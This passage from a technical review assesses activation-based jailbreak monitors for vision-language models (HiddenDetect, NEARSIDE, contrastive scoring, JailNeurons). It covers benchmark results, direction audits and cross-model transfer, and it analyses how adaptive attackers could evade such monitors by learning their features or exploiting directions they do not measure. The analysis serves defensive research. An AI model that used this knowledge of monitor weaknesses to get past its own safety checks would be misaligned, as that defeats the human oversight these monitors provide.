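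Jiang and colleagues then chose the layers by running six safe and six unsafe prompts through the model and calculating, for each layer, how much higher the average refusal strength was for the unsafe ones. The monitor uses every layer from the first to the last whose gap exceeds that of the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, these are layers 16 to 29. The monitor adds up the refusal strengths over this range, counting the two end layers at half weight, and flags the input if the total is above a threshold.

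Jiang and colleagues found that the choice of layers greatly affected AUROC. FigStep is an attack that presents a harmful request as text in an image, and MM-SafetyBench is a collection that combines such text with generated pictures.

| Layers used | FigStep text | FigStep images | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the chosen layers | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |
| All layers | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
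| Chosen layers | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |

Twelve prompts are a small sample for choosing layers. Some of the unsafe prompts were images containing text, so the chosen layers suited a style of attack that also appears in the tests.

In the main comparison, HiddenDetect had a higher AUROC than all the other methods on every model and test set. XSTest, one of the test sets, mixes unsafe text prompts with safe ones that only sound dangerous.

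| Model | XSTest | FigStep text | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 |

The method works only if a model that is about to comply still shows some sign of refusal in its activations. Jiang and colleagues found that the refusal signal is weaker in jailbreaks than in plain harmful requests and peaks in later layers, especially when the jailbreak includes a generated image. In the final layer of LLaVA, many malicious inputs had lower refusal scores than benign ones.

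### Representational Contrastive Scoring: distances to known examples

A monitor that uses a single direction reduces each activation to one number before making any comparison. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 256 numbers and measures how close they are to those from earlier benign and malicious inputs.

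They began by choosing a layer, using pairs of prompts that are nearly identical in wording but differ in intent. One prompt, for example, asks how to snipe the best deals on a shopping site, and its partner asks how to snipe someone there. Since the topic and style are the same, any separation between the two groups should reflect the intent. Hua and colleagues rated every layer on three measures with equal weight:

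- the width of the margin that a linear support vector machine finds between the groups;
- how much closer each activation lies to its own group than to the other;
- the distance between the centres of the groups, divided by their average spread.

Middle layers came out best, such as layers 14 to 16 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 20 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

A small neural network then compresses the 4,096 numbers at the last token to 256. Training pulls inputs from the same dataset together and pushes different datasets apart. It also pushes the centre of all malicious inputs away from the centre of all benign ones. The compression is nonlinear, unlike a projection onto a direction.

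Hua and colleagues tried two ways of scoring the result. The first, Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD), describes each training dataset d by its average μ_d and covariance matrix Σ_d. The distance of a new input z from that dataset is

M_d(z) = √((z − μ_d)ᵀ Σ_d⁻¹ (z − μ_d)),

which measures how far z lies from the centre in units of the dataset's own spread. The score is the distance to the nearest benign dataset minus the distance to the nearest malicious one. Suppose, in one dimension, that an input lies 6 units from the centre of a benign dataset with a standard deviation of 3, and 4 units from the centre of a malicious dataset with a standard deviation of 1. The distances are 2 and 4, so the score is −2 and points to a benign input, even though the malicious centre is closer in plain units.

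The alternative, K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD), makes no assumption about the shape of the datasets. It scales every vector to length one, then subtracts the distance to the 50th nearest malicious training input from the distance to the 50th nearest benign one. If the malicious distance is 0.4 and the benign distance is 0.9, the score is 0.5, which suggests an attack. For an unusual but harmless input, the malicious distance could be 1.3 and the benign distance 1.2. A monitor trained only on benign inputs would flag this input because it is far from all of them, but its KCD score is only −0.1.

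The tests used different datasets from the training.

| | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 782 text prompts, 218 prompts with images | 550 text prompts, 450 prompts with images |
| Malicious | 450 text prompts, 550 image jailbreaks of two types | 550 text prompts, 200 adversarial images, 150 images with lettering |

Hua and colleagues took both the 550 image jailbreaks used in training and the 150 images with lettering used in testing from JailBreakV-28K, but they kept the lettering attack out of training. The results are averages over 20 training runs.

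| Model and layer | Score | AUROC | Malicious inputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, layer 16 | KCD | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, layer 16 | MCD | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layer 22 | KCD | 0.961 | 96.3% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layer 22 | MCD | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| InternVL3-8B, layer 21 | KCD | 0.926 | 97.5% | 15.5% |
| InternVL3-8B, layer 21 | MCD | 0.962 | 95.2% | 17.0% |

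The AUROC is high even though the monitor was not trained on these attacks. The false-alarm rates are also high, because Hua and colleagues set the thresholds on training data, and those thresholds were too low for the new benign inputs. NEARSIDE's threshold on Harm-Data was instead too high. In both cases, the scores separated the two groups much better than the chosen threshold did.

Hua and colleagues also found that averaging the activations of all tokens at layer 16 of LLaVA, instead of taking the last one, reduced the AUROC to about 0.73. Using all 4,096 numbers without compression gave 0.961 for KCD and 0.950 for MCD, so the signal on LLaVA was already strong before compression improved it. Compression helped more on InternVL3, where it raised MCD from 0.810 to 0.950 at layer 20. Applying the contrastive idea to vectors from CLIP, a separate model that turns images and text into comparable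 vectors, gave 0.915. This suggests that the protected model's own activations contain safety information that general-purpose vectors lack.

### JailNeurons: selected numbers from many layers

In *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) argued that a single layer is not enough to detect jailbreaks. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of each layer in four models, using one type of attack and one benign dataset at a time. At nearly every layer, the classifiers separated the data they were trained on almost perfectly. But when the researchers tested the classifiers for one of the models, Janus-Pro-7B, on other attacks and benign datasets, accuracy at every layer fell below 80 per cent on at least one test.

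Their monitor, JDJN, combines layers but takes only some of the numbers from each. Gan and colleagues call these numbers neurons, and "JailNeurons" are those that seem to make a jailbreak work. To find them, they take jailbreaks that succeeded and search for the smallest intervention in a layer that would have made the model refuse. Each number o_j in the layer's output gets a mask value m_j between 0 and 1, and the model continues with

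(1 − m_j) × o_j

in its place. A mask value of 0 leaves the number alone, and a value of 1 removes it. For the output (2, −1, 3) and the mask (0, 0.5, 1), the model continues with (2, −0.5, 0).

The search minimises

λ Σ m_j + L,

where L is small when the model is likely to begin its answer with a refusal such as "Sorry". The first term makes every intervention costly, so the mask stays near zero except where it helps to restore the refusal. Gan and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and kept the numbers whose mask value exceeded 0.4 in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, or 0.2 in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. In the example, a limit of 0.4 would keep the second and third numbers.

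They did this for every fifth layer in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which gives seven of the 32 layers, and for every third layer in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro. The monitor joins the selected numbers from all these layers into one vector, and a support vector machine classifies it. The masks are used only to choose the numbers, so the model runs unchanged when the monitor is in use.

Gan and colleagues trained one version on JailBreakV and another on FigStep, with benign images from MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about pictures. They measured the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent. All the test attacks had succeeded against the target model. JAMLLM, the third attack, makes small, calculated changes to an image.

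| Model | Trained on | JailBreakV | FigStep | JAMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | JailBreakV | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep | 73.2% | 100% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | JailBreakV | 99.6% | 100% | 85.3% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | FigStep | 83.8% | 100% | 77.6% |

JailBreakV includes attacks of the FigStep type, so only JAMLLM is new to the version trained on JailBreakV. That version still caught 94.2 per cent of the JAMLLM attacks on LLaVA, while the one trained on FigStep caught only 52.4 per cent. Both versions use the same method, so the gap comes from the variety of attacks in the training data. Steganalysts similarly found that a detector works best on the embedding algorithms it was trained on.

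### Why HiddenDetect scored lower in later tests

Both 2026 studies used HiddenDetect as a baseline and found it weaker than Jiang and colleagues had. Hua and colleagues first tested it on LLaVA, using a set-up borrowed from another detector.

| Malicious inputs | AUROC in the original study | AUROC in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.997 | 0.827 |
| FigStep images | 0.846 | 0.577 |

Jiang and colleagues used all of MM-Vet as benign inputs, while Hua and colleagues used a fifth of its successor, MM-Vet-v2, or about a hundred inputs. With that many inputs, chance alone can't explain a fall from 0.846 to 0.577. The two studies may also have selected different attacks from each collection, and neither isolates the cause.

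On Hua and colleagues' mixed benchmark, HiddenDetect reached 0.901 on LLaVA-1.6-7B, close to its original average of 0.922. The text prompts, which make up 1,100 of the 1,900 test inputs, explain much of this agreement. They come from XSTest and the FigStep text set that Jiang and colleagues compiled, and HiddenDetect originally scored 0.868 and 0.976 on these sets, respectively.

The mixed benchmark is also harder because Hua and colleagues ranked all inputs together, whereas Jiang and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each test set and averaged them. Suppose that a malicious text scores 0.30, a benign text 0.20, a malicious image 0.15 and a benign image 0.10. The malicious input scores higher within each modality, so both separate AUROCs are 1. In the pooled ranking, the malicious image scores below the benign text, so only three of the four malicious-benign pairs are in the right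 order and the AUROC is 0.75. The pooled AUROC is more relevant to an operator who applies one threshold to all traffic.

Gan and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent. On LLaVA-1.5, HiddenDetect caught 33.5 per cent of the JailBreakV attacks, 55.2 per cent of FigStep and 34.0 per cent of JAMLLM. The FigStep result doesn't contradict the original AUROC of 0.846. If benign and malicious scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to catching only about 43 per cent of attacks at 5 per cent false alarms. The AUROC therefore gives too favourable a picture for the operator of a busy service, who needs few false alarms.

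### What an image does to the activations

The tests measure how well each monitor separates particular datasets, but not what the directions represent. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, July 2026) studies this in five models, at three layers each. It examines defences that subtract a direction from the activations to restore refusals, but its measurements also apply to monitors.

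For each prompt, the researchers recorded the activation without an image, with a benign image and with a jailbreak image. They subtracted the activation without an image from each of the other two to get the shifts. They then averaged the shifts for each image type over many prompts and calculated the cosine between the benign and jailbreak averages.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
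|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

In the main test case, layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cosine was 0.949, an angle of about 18 degrees. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine close to zero. Most of the shift therefore reflects the presence of an image, whatever the image shows.

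Yin and colleagues' figures suggest that the size of the shift is only a small part of the difference between benign and jailbreak images, although they conclude that the shifts differ in size and not in direction. Jailbreak images did push the activations further in the main test case. But using the projection onto the shared direction to tell the two groups apart gave an average AUROC of only 0.66 over all models and layers, and 0.68 in the main test case. A classifier that used the full activation averaged 0.988, and removing the shared direction first changed its results by less than 0.01, so most of the useful information must lie in other directions.

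A detector can separate benign images from jailbreak images even when the cosine between their activation shifts is 0.949. Suppose that a benign image shifts the activation by (5, 0, 0) and a jailbreak image shifts it by (6, 2, 0), which gives that cosine. Along the shared direction (1, 0, 0), the two images score 5 and 6. Along the difference between the shifts, (1, 2, 0), they score 2.2 and 4.5, which more than doubles the gap. NEARSIDE uses a difference of this kind, so the part of the shift that all images have in common cancels out.

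The shared direction affects the model's behaviour. Yin and colleagues took 63 jailbreak prompts that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused when given no image, and subtracted the benign-image direction at layer 16, scaled to the length of each prompt's shift.

| Condition | Share of prompts refused |
|---|---|
| No image | 1.000 |
| Jailbreak image | 0.159 |
| Jailbreak image, shared direction subtracted | 0.619 |
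| Jailbreak image, random direction of equal size subtracted | 0.159 |

The number of refusals rose from 10 to 39. Subtracting a random direction served as a control, because any large disturbance might have made the model refuse. Across all five models, subtracting the shared direction restored clearly more refusals than subtracting the random one in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer, or 11 after correcting for multiple comparisons.

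The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. In another run that mixed the prompts used to estimate the direction with held-out prompts, the refusal rate for the same model and layer was 0.349 instead of 0.619. Yin and colleagues measured refusal by looking for typical refusal words at the start of the answer. When another language model judged the answers, it counted far more refusals before any subtraction, and the average gain across models and layers fell from 0.41 to 0.08. The experiments also assume that the attacker does not adapt.

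Yin and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from text prompts alone, as the difference between a model's activations on prompts it refused and on prompts it answered. The cosine similarity between this direction and the benign-image shift was positive in all 15 cases and averaged 0.35. If this holds for the models on which Jiang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect, adding even a harmless image would change a refusal score somewhat, making it harder to find one threshold that suits prompts both with and without images.

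### Using one model's direction in another

A direction that worked in every model would save operators from collecting attacks for each one, but it would also give attackers a common target. The two studies that tested whether directions transfer between models seem to disagree. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B both have 5,120 numbers per activation, so Yin and colleagues could copy the image direction from one to the other. The cosine between the two models' directions was at most 0.04. Pixtral refused 75 per cent of 20 jailbreak prompts when they subtracted its own direction at layer 20, but only 10 per cent when they subtracted LLaVA's, slightly fewer than with no subtraction.

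Huang and colleagues, however, report that NEARSIDE's attack direction transfers between LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. They ran 5,000 benign inputs through both models and reduced each model's activations to the 2,048 directions along which they vary most. They then fitted a matrix W that turns one model's reduced activations into approximations of the other's, and applied W to the attack direction. This required no attacks on the second model. They also tried copying the direction without W.

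| Direction from | Used on | Test set | Accuracy with W | Accuracy without W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | HH-RLHF | 64.3% | 50.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | D-corpus | 69.4% | 53.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | Harm-Data | 74.7% | 53.7% |
| LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | HH-RLHF | 77.8% | 32.8% |
| LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | D-corpus | 80.4% | 71.0% |
| LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | Harm-Data | 97.1% | 23.9% |

Without W, accuracy was near or below chance in five of the six tests, which agrees with the audit. On Harm-Data, the direction copied from LLaVA flagged about 75 per cent of MiniGPT-4's benign inputs and 22 per cent of the adversarial ones.

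Copying a direction from one model to another fails because each model arranges its numbers differently during training. Suppose one model stores a property in its first number and another stores the same property in its second. Their directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a cosine of zero. A matrix that swaps the first two numbers turns one direction into the other. W does the same for a rearrangement that mixes thousands of numbers. Benign inputs are enough to learn W because they show how the two spaces correspond.

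The two results are therefore compatible. Yin and colleagues did not fit a map between their models, so their audit does not show whether a mapped direction would have worked. Huang and colleagues tested only one pair of models, built on closely related language models, and measured detection rather than recovery of refusals.

Even with W, the threshold may not carry over. When Huang and colleagues kept 256 directions instead of 2,048, the detector transferred from MiniGPT-4 to LLaVA caught every adversarial image in D-corpus but also flagged about 98 per cent of the benign ones. They had calculated the threshold from MiniGPT-4's activations mapped through W. An operator who borrows a direction can reset the threshold using benign inputs to her own model, which she already needs to fit W.

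## Does the steganographic dynamic apply to these monitors?

HUGO and MOD evaded the detectors of their time because their designers knew which features those detectors used and could hide a message while barely changing them. The same thing could happen to an activation monitor if four premises hold:

1. The monitor bases its decision on a fixed feature that is much smaller than the activation space.
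2. The attacker can compute or estimate that feature.
3. A jailbreak can still succeed while the feature looks benign.
4. The operator does not respond in time.

The argument holds only if all four conditions are met. For example, knowing a monitor's direction exactly doesn't help an attacker if every input that scores as benign also fails as a jailbreak, and finding a gap helps little if the operator closes it the next day.

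### The attackers in the published tests

The most direct test would give an attacker full knowledge of a monitor and count the inputs that both pass the monitor and get the forbidden answer. Three studies of monitors for vision-language models and one study of defences that subtract a direction did not run this test.

| Study | Attacks tested | Position on adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Adversarial images, with four limits on the size of the change | Present NEARSIDE as a detector for the attacks they examined |
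| Jiang and colleagues | Existing text jailbreaks, lettering in images, generated scenes | Concede that some inputs may evade detection |
| Hua and colleagues | An attack type held out of training, existing adversarial images, multi-turn conversations | Acknowledge that attackers could study the method |
| Yin and colleagues | Eleven existing kinds of attack | Assume a static attacker and leave adaptive ones to future work |

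Holding one type of attack out of the training data makes a test harder, but it doesn't show how the monitor handles an adaptive attacker. The held-out attack wasn't designed to evade the monitor, so whether the monitor detects it is partly luck. An adaptive attacker searches for inputs that fall on the benign side of the monitor's threshold.

Jiang and colleagues suggest adjusting HiddenDetect's threshold over time. This helps only while attacks still tend to score higher than benign inputs. Once both have the same distribution of scores, any threshold that catches 90 per cent of attacks also flags 90 per cent of benign inputs.

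Yin and colleagues state their assumptions about the attacker most clearly. The attacker supplies a jailbreak image but does not know the direction, the prompts used to estimate it or the layer. They argue that two design choices limit the risk from stronger attackers: they estimate the direction from benign images only, and they set the strength of the subtraction separately for each prompt, so nobody can calculate it in advance. Neither choice offers much protection against someone who has the model's weights, because that person can also estimate the direction from benign images and can calculate the strength for any prompt.

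Optimised inputs have evaded activation monitors in text-only language models, so a high detection rate against static attacks is weak evidence of security. Without a direct test on vision-language models, the argument that the steganographic dynamic applies to their monitors depends on the four premises.

### A small feature from a large activation space

A model such as LLaVA produces more than 100,000 numbers for each token. NEARSIDE and HiddenDetect each derive a single score from them, and the monitors built by Hua and colleagues use 256 numbers. These features stay the same until the operator retrains the monitor, so the first premise holds for all these designs.

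A monitor that reads only one direction can still be hard to evade. A linear steganalysis detector also has only one direction, and it was hard to evade because embedders couldn't adjust its features separately. A jailbreak attacker has a similar difficulty, because every change to the image passes through an encoder and many layers before it reaches the monitored activation, so the attacker can't set the activation's values one by one. A small feature is an easy target only if the attacker can control it and still have the attack work.

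### What an attacker can learn about the monitor

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the monitor, so they have nothing to evade. Monitors protect hosted services, and what an attacker can learn depends on which model the service runs.

The most exposed services run a model that anyone can download, so an attacker can compute the same activations as the service. Jiang and colleagues published HiddenDetect's 20 refusal words, the twelve prompts used to choose its layers and the selection rule, so an attacker with the model has only the threshold left to guess. NEARSIDE and the contrastive monitors also depend on training data, which an operator can keep private.

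Private data may not make a monitor very different, though. Hua and colleagues repeated their layer selection with four other sets of prompts, including some in which the benign and malicious prompts were not matched. On LLaVA, the three best layers were always between 14 and 20. Yin and colleagues needed only 50 to 97 benign prompts to estimate an image direction for each model and layer, which took minutes on one GPU.

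However, training on the same data can produce somewhat different monitors. Hua and colleagues ran the training 20 times from different random starting points. The false-alarm rate of the nearest-neighbour score at layer 16 of LLaVA averaged about 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points and a low of 1.7 per cent. The researchers attribute the variation to fitting about a million parameters on only 2,000 examples. An outsider who repeats the training would therefore get a similar monitor but not an exact copy. None of these studies measured how often two such monitors disagree about the same input.

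If the service runs a closed model, an attacker may develop an image on a similar open model and then use it against the service. Neither study of transfer tested whether an image that a monitor on one model classifies as benign would also pass a monitor on another. They tested whether directions transfer between models. Copied directions mostly failed, and Huang and colleagues could transfer one only after fitting a map on benign activations from both models, which an outsider to a closed service does not have. These results don't rule out the attack, because one image may affect the same property in two models even if they represent it along unrelated directions.

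An attacker with neither the weights nor a similar model can only send queries. Each query reveals at most whether the service blocked the input, and even that is unclear if the reply to a blocked request looks like an ordinary refusal. HUGO's designers, by contrast, could compute published features on their own computers as often as they liked. The second premise is therefore strong for services built on open models and much weaker for closed ones.

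### A jailbreak has to change what the model does

The third premise of the analogy is the easiest to challenge. A hidden message does not have to affect any program or viewer. Bob recovers it with a key, so Alice can place it wherever the steganalyst is not measuring. A jailbreak, however, has to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and the model computes its answer from the same activations that the monitor uses. If the monitored feature makes the model comply, an attacker cannot make that feature look benign without undoing the attack.

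This objection is decisive only if the feature captures everything that causes the model to comply. Suppose the model complies with a harmful request when 0.6x + 0.8y is at least 3, where x and y are two numbers in the activation. One monitor flags inputs with x above 2. Another uses the causal direction itself and flags inputs with 0.6x + 0.8y above 2.5.

| Input | x | y | 0.6x + 0.8y | Model complies | Monitor on x | Monitor on the causal direction |
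|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | Yes | Flags | Flags |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | Yes | Passes | Flags |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | No | Passes | Passes |

The monitor on x looks good if the attacks in its test set all resemble input A. It misses input B, which has the same effect on the model but relies mostly on y. No successful attack can evade the monitor on the causal direction. How secure a real monitor is against adaptive attackers depends on which of these two monitors it resembles more.

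### How much of a jailbreak runs through one direction

The experiments by Yin and colleagues give a rough measure. Their models refused all the test prompts when there was no image, so each prompt that a model answered with a jailbreak image counts as a lost refusal. The researchers then subtracted one of three directions from the activations:

- the average shift caused by a benign image (the image direction);
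- the average difference between the shifts caused by jailbreak and benign images (the attack direction), which they constructed in the same way as NEARSIDE's direction;
- the refusal direction found from text prompts.

The table shows the share of lost refusals that each subtraction restored, calculated from refusal rates pooled over five models and three layers per model. HADES is another collection of image jailbreaks.

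| Attack collection | Image direction | Attack direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 42% | 53% | 26% |
| HADES | 29% | 41% | 26% |
| JailBreakV | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 18% | 25% | 15% |

A single direction restored at most about half of the lost refusals, and at most a quarter on MM-SafetyBench. Most of the effect of those attacks seems to depend on something other than that direction, as it does for input B.

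The pooled figures combine layers with very different results. In a separate test on held-out prompts, subtracting the image direction raised the refusal rate by 0.06 to 0.29 at the early layers and by 0.54 to 0.79 at the late ones. The late-layer gains amount to most of the refusals that the jailbreak images had removed. For 40 prompts at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the refusal rate also rose with the size of the subtraction, from 0.100 with none to 0.325 at the normal size and 0.725 at twice that size. However, a larger subtraction also disturbs the model more.

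A feature from a late layer may therefore be harder to separate from the model's behaviour. But Hua and colleagues found that middle layers were best for detecting static attacks, so the layer with the best test score may not be the hardest to evade.

Another result from the audit suggests that a projection can change considerably while the model's behaviour hardly does. Yin and colleagues tried a defence that only adds an instruction to the prompt. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, making the instruction more emphatic lengthened the average shift from 20.1 to 24.1 but reduced its cosine with the image direction from 0.62 to 0.37. Multiplying these averages gives projections of about 12.5 and 8.9, a fall of more than a quarter. Yet refusals rose only from 10 to 14 of the 63 prompts. The result shows that a direction can influence refusals when researchers subtract it and still poorly predict whether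 the model will refuse. It does not show that any of the monitors would fail, because none of them uses this direction.

The position of the activation also limits how much it can reveal. In the last layer, the activation at the last token of the input determines the probabilities for the first word of the answer. Later words depend on later activations, which can draw on the whole input again. Hua and colleagues show a reply from Qwen2.5-VL that begins with a standard refusal and then gives the forbidden answer anyway. A monitor that stops once the answer begins cannot measure what happens between the refusal and the forbidden answer.

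### When success lowers the score

The objection so far rests on the assumption that a successful jailbreak pushes the monitored feature towards "malicious". This is plausible for NEARSIDE, whose direction represents the change from a harmless answer to a harmful one. An attacker who wants both a harmful answer and a low score has aims that at least partly conflict.

A jailbreak succeeds by preventing a refusal, which also helps it evade HiddenDetect, because the monitor measures how strongly the activations resemble a refusal. Jailbreaks weaken and delay this signal, and Jiang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the signal peaked later. The monitor works on static attacks because they don't fully suppress the signal. A jailbreak that suppressed it more might be both more effective and harder to detect.

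They also tested whether the monitored layers contribute to refusals. When they multiplied the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 1.2, the model rejected 49 harmless questions that contained alarming words, up from 33. This links the monitored layers to the model's behaviour, but it does not protect the monitor, because a jailbreak has to weaken whatever causes refusals.

A related problem affects any monitor that looks for signs of compliance. Models comply with ordinary requests all the time, so compliance is suspicious only when the request is harmful. Liang and colleagues' distinction between safe, unsafe and attacked inputs makes this easier to see.

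| Input | Activations indicate a harmful request | Model is about to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | Yes |
| Unsafe | Yes | No |
| Attacked, with signs of harm remaining | Yes | Yes |
| Attacked, with no signs of harm remaining | No | Yes |

The last row is identical to the first on these two features. Nobody knows how often a jailbreak can reach that state. The model has to process a request to answer it, so the request's content should leave some trace, but that trace may not be where the monitor measures. For example, multi-turn attacks spread a harmful request over several messages that seem harmless. Hua and colleagues found that their monitors missed most of these attacks before being trained on any.

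Test scores can overstate the link between a feature and the success of an attack. When Hua and colleagues investigated why a competing method did badly on Qwen2.5-VL, they found that the model refused most of the adversarial images in their test set on its own. These images still counted as malicious inputs for every monitor. Catching failed attacks may help an operator find abusive users, but it is weak evidence that a monitor can catch successful ones, which are the most important to stop. The tests of NEARSIDE and JDJN avoided this problem by including only successful attacks.

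A monitor may also learn something unrelated to the cause. Hua and colleagues cite a study of text-only models suggesting that classifiers trained on activations may rely on superficial wording and trigger words. They used closely matched pairs of prompts to choose their layers, which reduces this risk. But they trained the compression network on whole datasets and rewarded it for telling those datasets apart, so it may have learned differences in style as well as intent. An attacker could change the style of an input without weakening the attack.

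### Images give attackers more room than embedders have

Huang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of vision-language models partly to the "continuous and high-dimensional nature of visual inputs". A 512-by-512-pixel colour image contains 786,432 values, each of which can change in small steps. A sentence has far fewer parts, and replacing a single word can change its meaning. For any one monitored feature, many more images than sentences should therefore produce nearly the same value.

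Embedders also work with images, but under tighter restrictions than jailbreak attackers. Alice has to stay close to the photograph she starts from, because the steganalyst is looking for departures from ordinary photographs. An attacker can often submit any image. Users routinely send screenshots, diagrams and drawings, so an odd-looking picture is not in itself a reason to block a request. The attacker faces a similar restriction if the image has to look harmless to a person, for instance when someone else will upload it.

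The attacker also has no payload, whereas Alice's message sets a minimum on how much she must change, and each change adds evidence. A larger image gives the steganalyst more data, but a monitor that uses one activation still receives only 4,096 numbers from the last token, while the attacker gains more pixels to change.

This freedom helps only an attacker who uses it against the monitor. When Huang and colleagues loosened the limit on changes to the image, NEARSIDE caught more of the attacks. The attackers in that test used the looser limit to make the harmful answer more likely, which also made the images easier to detect.

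### Evidence left in other directions

Suppose that a monitor scores inputs on one feature, and that the scores for attacks and for benign inputs each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Attacks score 3 higher on average. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, the monitor misses 6.7 per cent of attacks and flags 6.7 per cent of benign inputs. If an attacker then finds attacks whose scores follow the same curve as benign inputs, P_E, the average of the two error rates, rises from 0.067 to 0.5. Even so, those attacks may leave traces in other features.

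Now suppose that these inputs still differ from benign ones by 0.5 standard deviations on each of 36 other directions, and that the scores vary independently. A detector that uses only one of these directions makes errors 40 per cent of the time. If the operator adds all 36 scores, the sums for the two kinds of input differ by 36 × 0.5 = 18 on average. The standard deviation of the sum is only √36 = 6, because independent variations partly cancel out. The separation is therefore 18/6 = 3 standard deviations, as large as it was before the attacker adapted.

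| Directions used | Separation | Errors of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 40.1% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 30.9% |
| 9 | 1.5 | 22.7% |
| 16 | 2.0 | 15.9% |
| 36 | 3.0 | 6.7% |

Independent gaps δ₁, δ₂, … combine to give a separation of √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). Many differences that are too small to be useful alone can therefore make a detector reliable when combined, which is how larger feature sets made MOD detectable.

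The example depends on several assumptions, and the recovery is smaller or absent when they fail. If the attacker accounts for all 36 directions and reduces each gap to 0.1, the combined separation is only 0.6 and the error rate is 38 per cent. If the inputs match benign ones in every respect the monitor can measure, there are no differences left to combine.

Correlation between the directions also weakens the result. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum rises from 6 to 12.7, the separation falls to 1.4 and the error rate rises to 24 per cent. Adding more directions of the same kind would help little, because the separation cannot exceed 0.5/√0.1, or about 1.6.

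A weighted sum of the scores can detect the remaining gaps only if they are also consistent from one attack to the next. If each attack leaves a gap of 0.5 that is equally likely to be positive or negative along each direction, the gaps average to zero and no weighted sum can detect them. The operator could instead measure an activation's distance from the benign average, which in this example would give an error rate of roughly a third.

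A hidden message can in principle be embedded without leaving a trace, but a jailbreak must change the model's behaviour, so it has to alter the computation somewhere. That makes a leftover difference more likely, though not certain, since the result may look like ordinary compliance. The need to change behaviour is the strongest objection to the analogy with steganography, and it is also a reason to measure more than one direction.

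The audit suggests that such differences exist in current attacks. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, the average AUROC of 0.663 for the projection onto the image direction means the curves are about 0.6 standard deviations apart, while the 0.988 for the full activation means they are about 3.2 apart. The full-activation AUROC barely changed when Yin and colleagues removed the image direction first. However, they trained and tested these classifiers on only 98 to 194 prompts for each model and layer, and the attacks were static. Removing a direction mathematically also leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, whereas an adaptive attacker would submit a different image, which might reduce the other differences as well.

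### How quickly the operator can respond

Steganalysts broke HUGO during the four-month BOSS contest. They had the embedding algorithm, so they could produce as many stego images as they wanted for training. The operator of a jailbreak monitor, however, usually has only the attacks that someone has noticed, and the monitor doesn't help find the ones it misses.

Once the operator has examples of a new attack, retraining can be quick. Hua and colleagues tested their monitors on 100 multi-turn attacks after adding between 0 and 50 similar attacks to the training data. Without any added attacks, accuracy on the new attacks was about 11 per cent. Adding five to ten improved it dramatically, and the monitors still performed reliably on the original test data.

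They explain this with a formula for the number of examples needed from each group of similar attacks:

n ≥ C × (r + 1)/ε² × ln(2K/δ).

Here r is roughly the number of independent directions in which the attacks in the group vary, ε is the acceptable error in the score, K is the number of groups, δ is the acceptable chance of failure and C is a constant. For r = 2, ε = 0.5, K = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 44C. Hua and colleagues put C between about 0.1 and 0.3, so the operator would need 4 to 13 examples. They inferred that range from the experiment, so the close fit does not confirm the formula. The formula is more useful for showing how the number of examples needed grows. If the attacks varied in 20 directions instead of two, the operator would need about seven times as many.

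An attacker who deliberately varies the attacks could therefore slow the operator down. The experiment did not include such an attacker, since its test attacks came from the same collection as the new training examples and nobody changed them in response to the retrained monitor. The experiment shows that an operator can close a known gap quickly, but not how soon an attacker would find another.

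Operators also have less time than steganalysts. A steganalyst can recheck a stored image years later with a better detector and still learn that it holds a message. A monitor has to stop an answer before the user sees it, so retraining protects only against later attempts.

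## Richer features and ensembles for activation monitors

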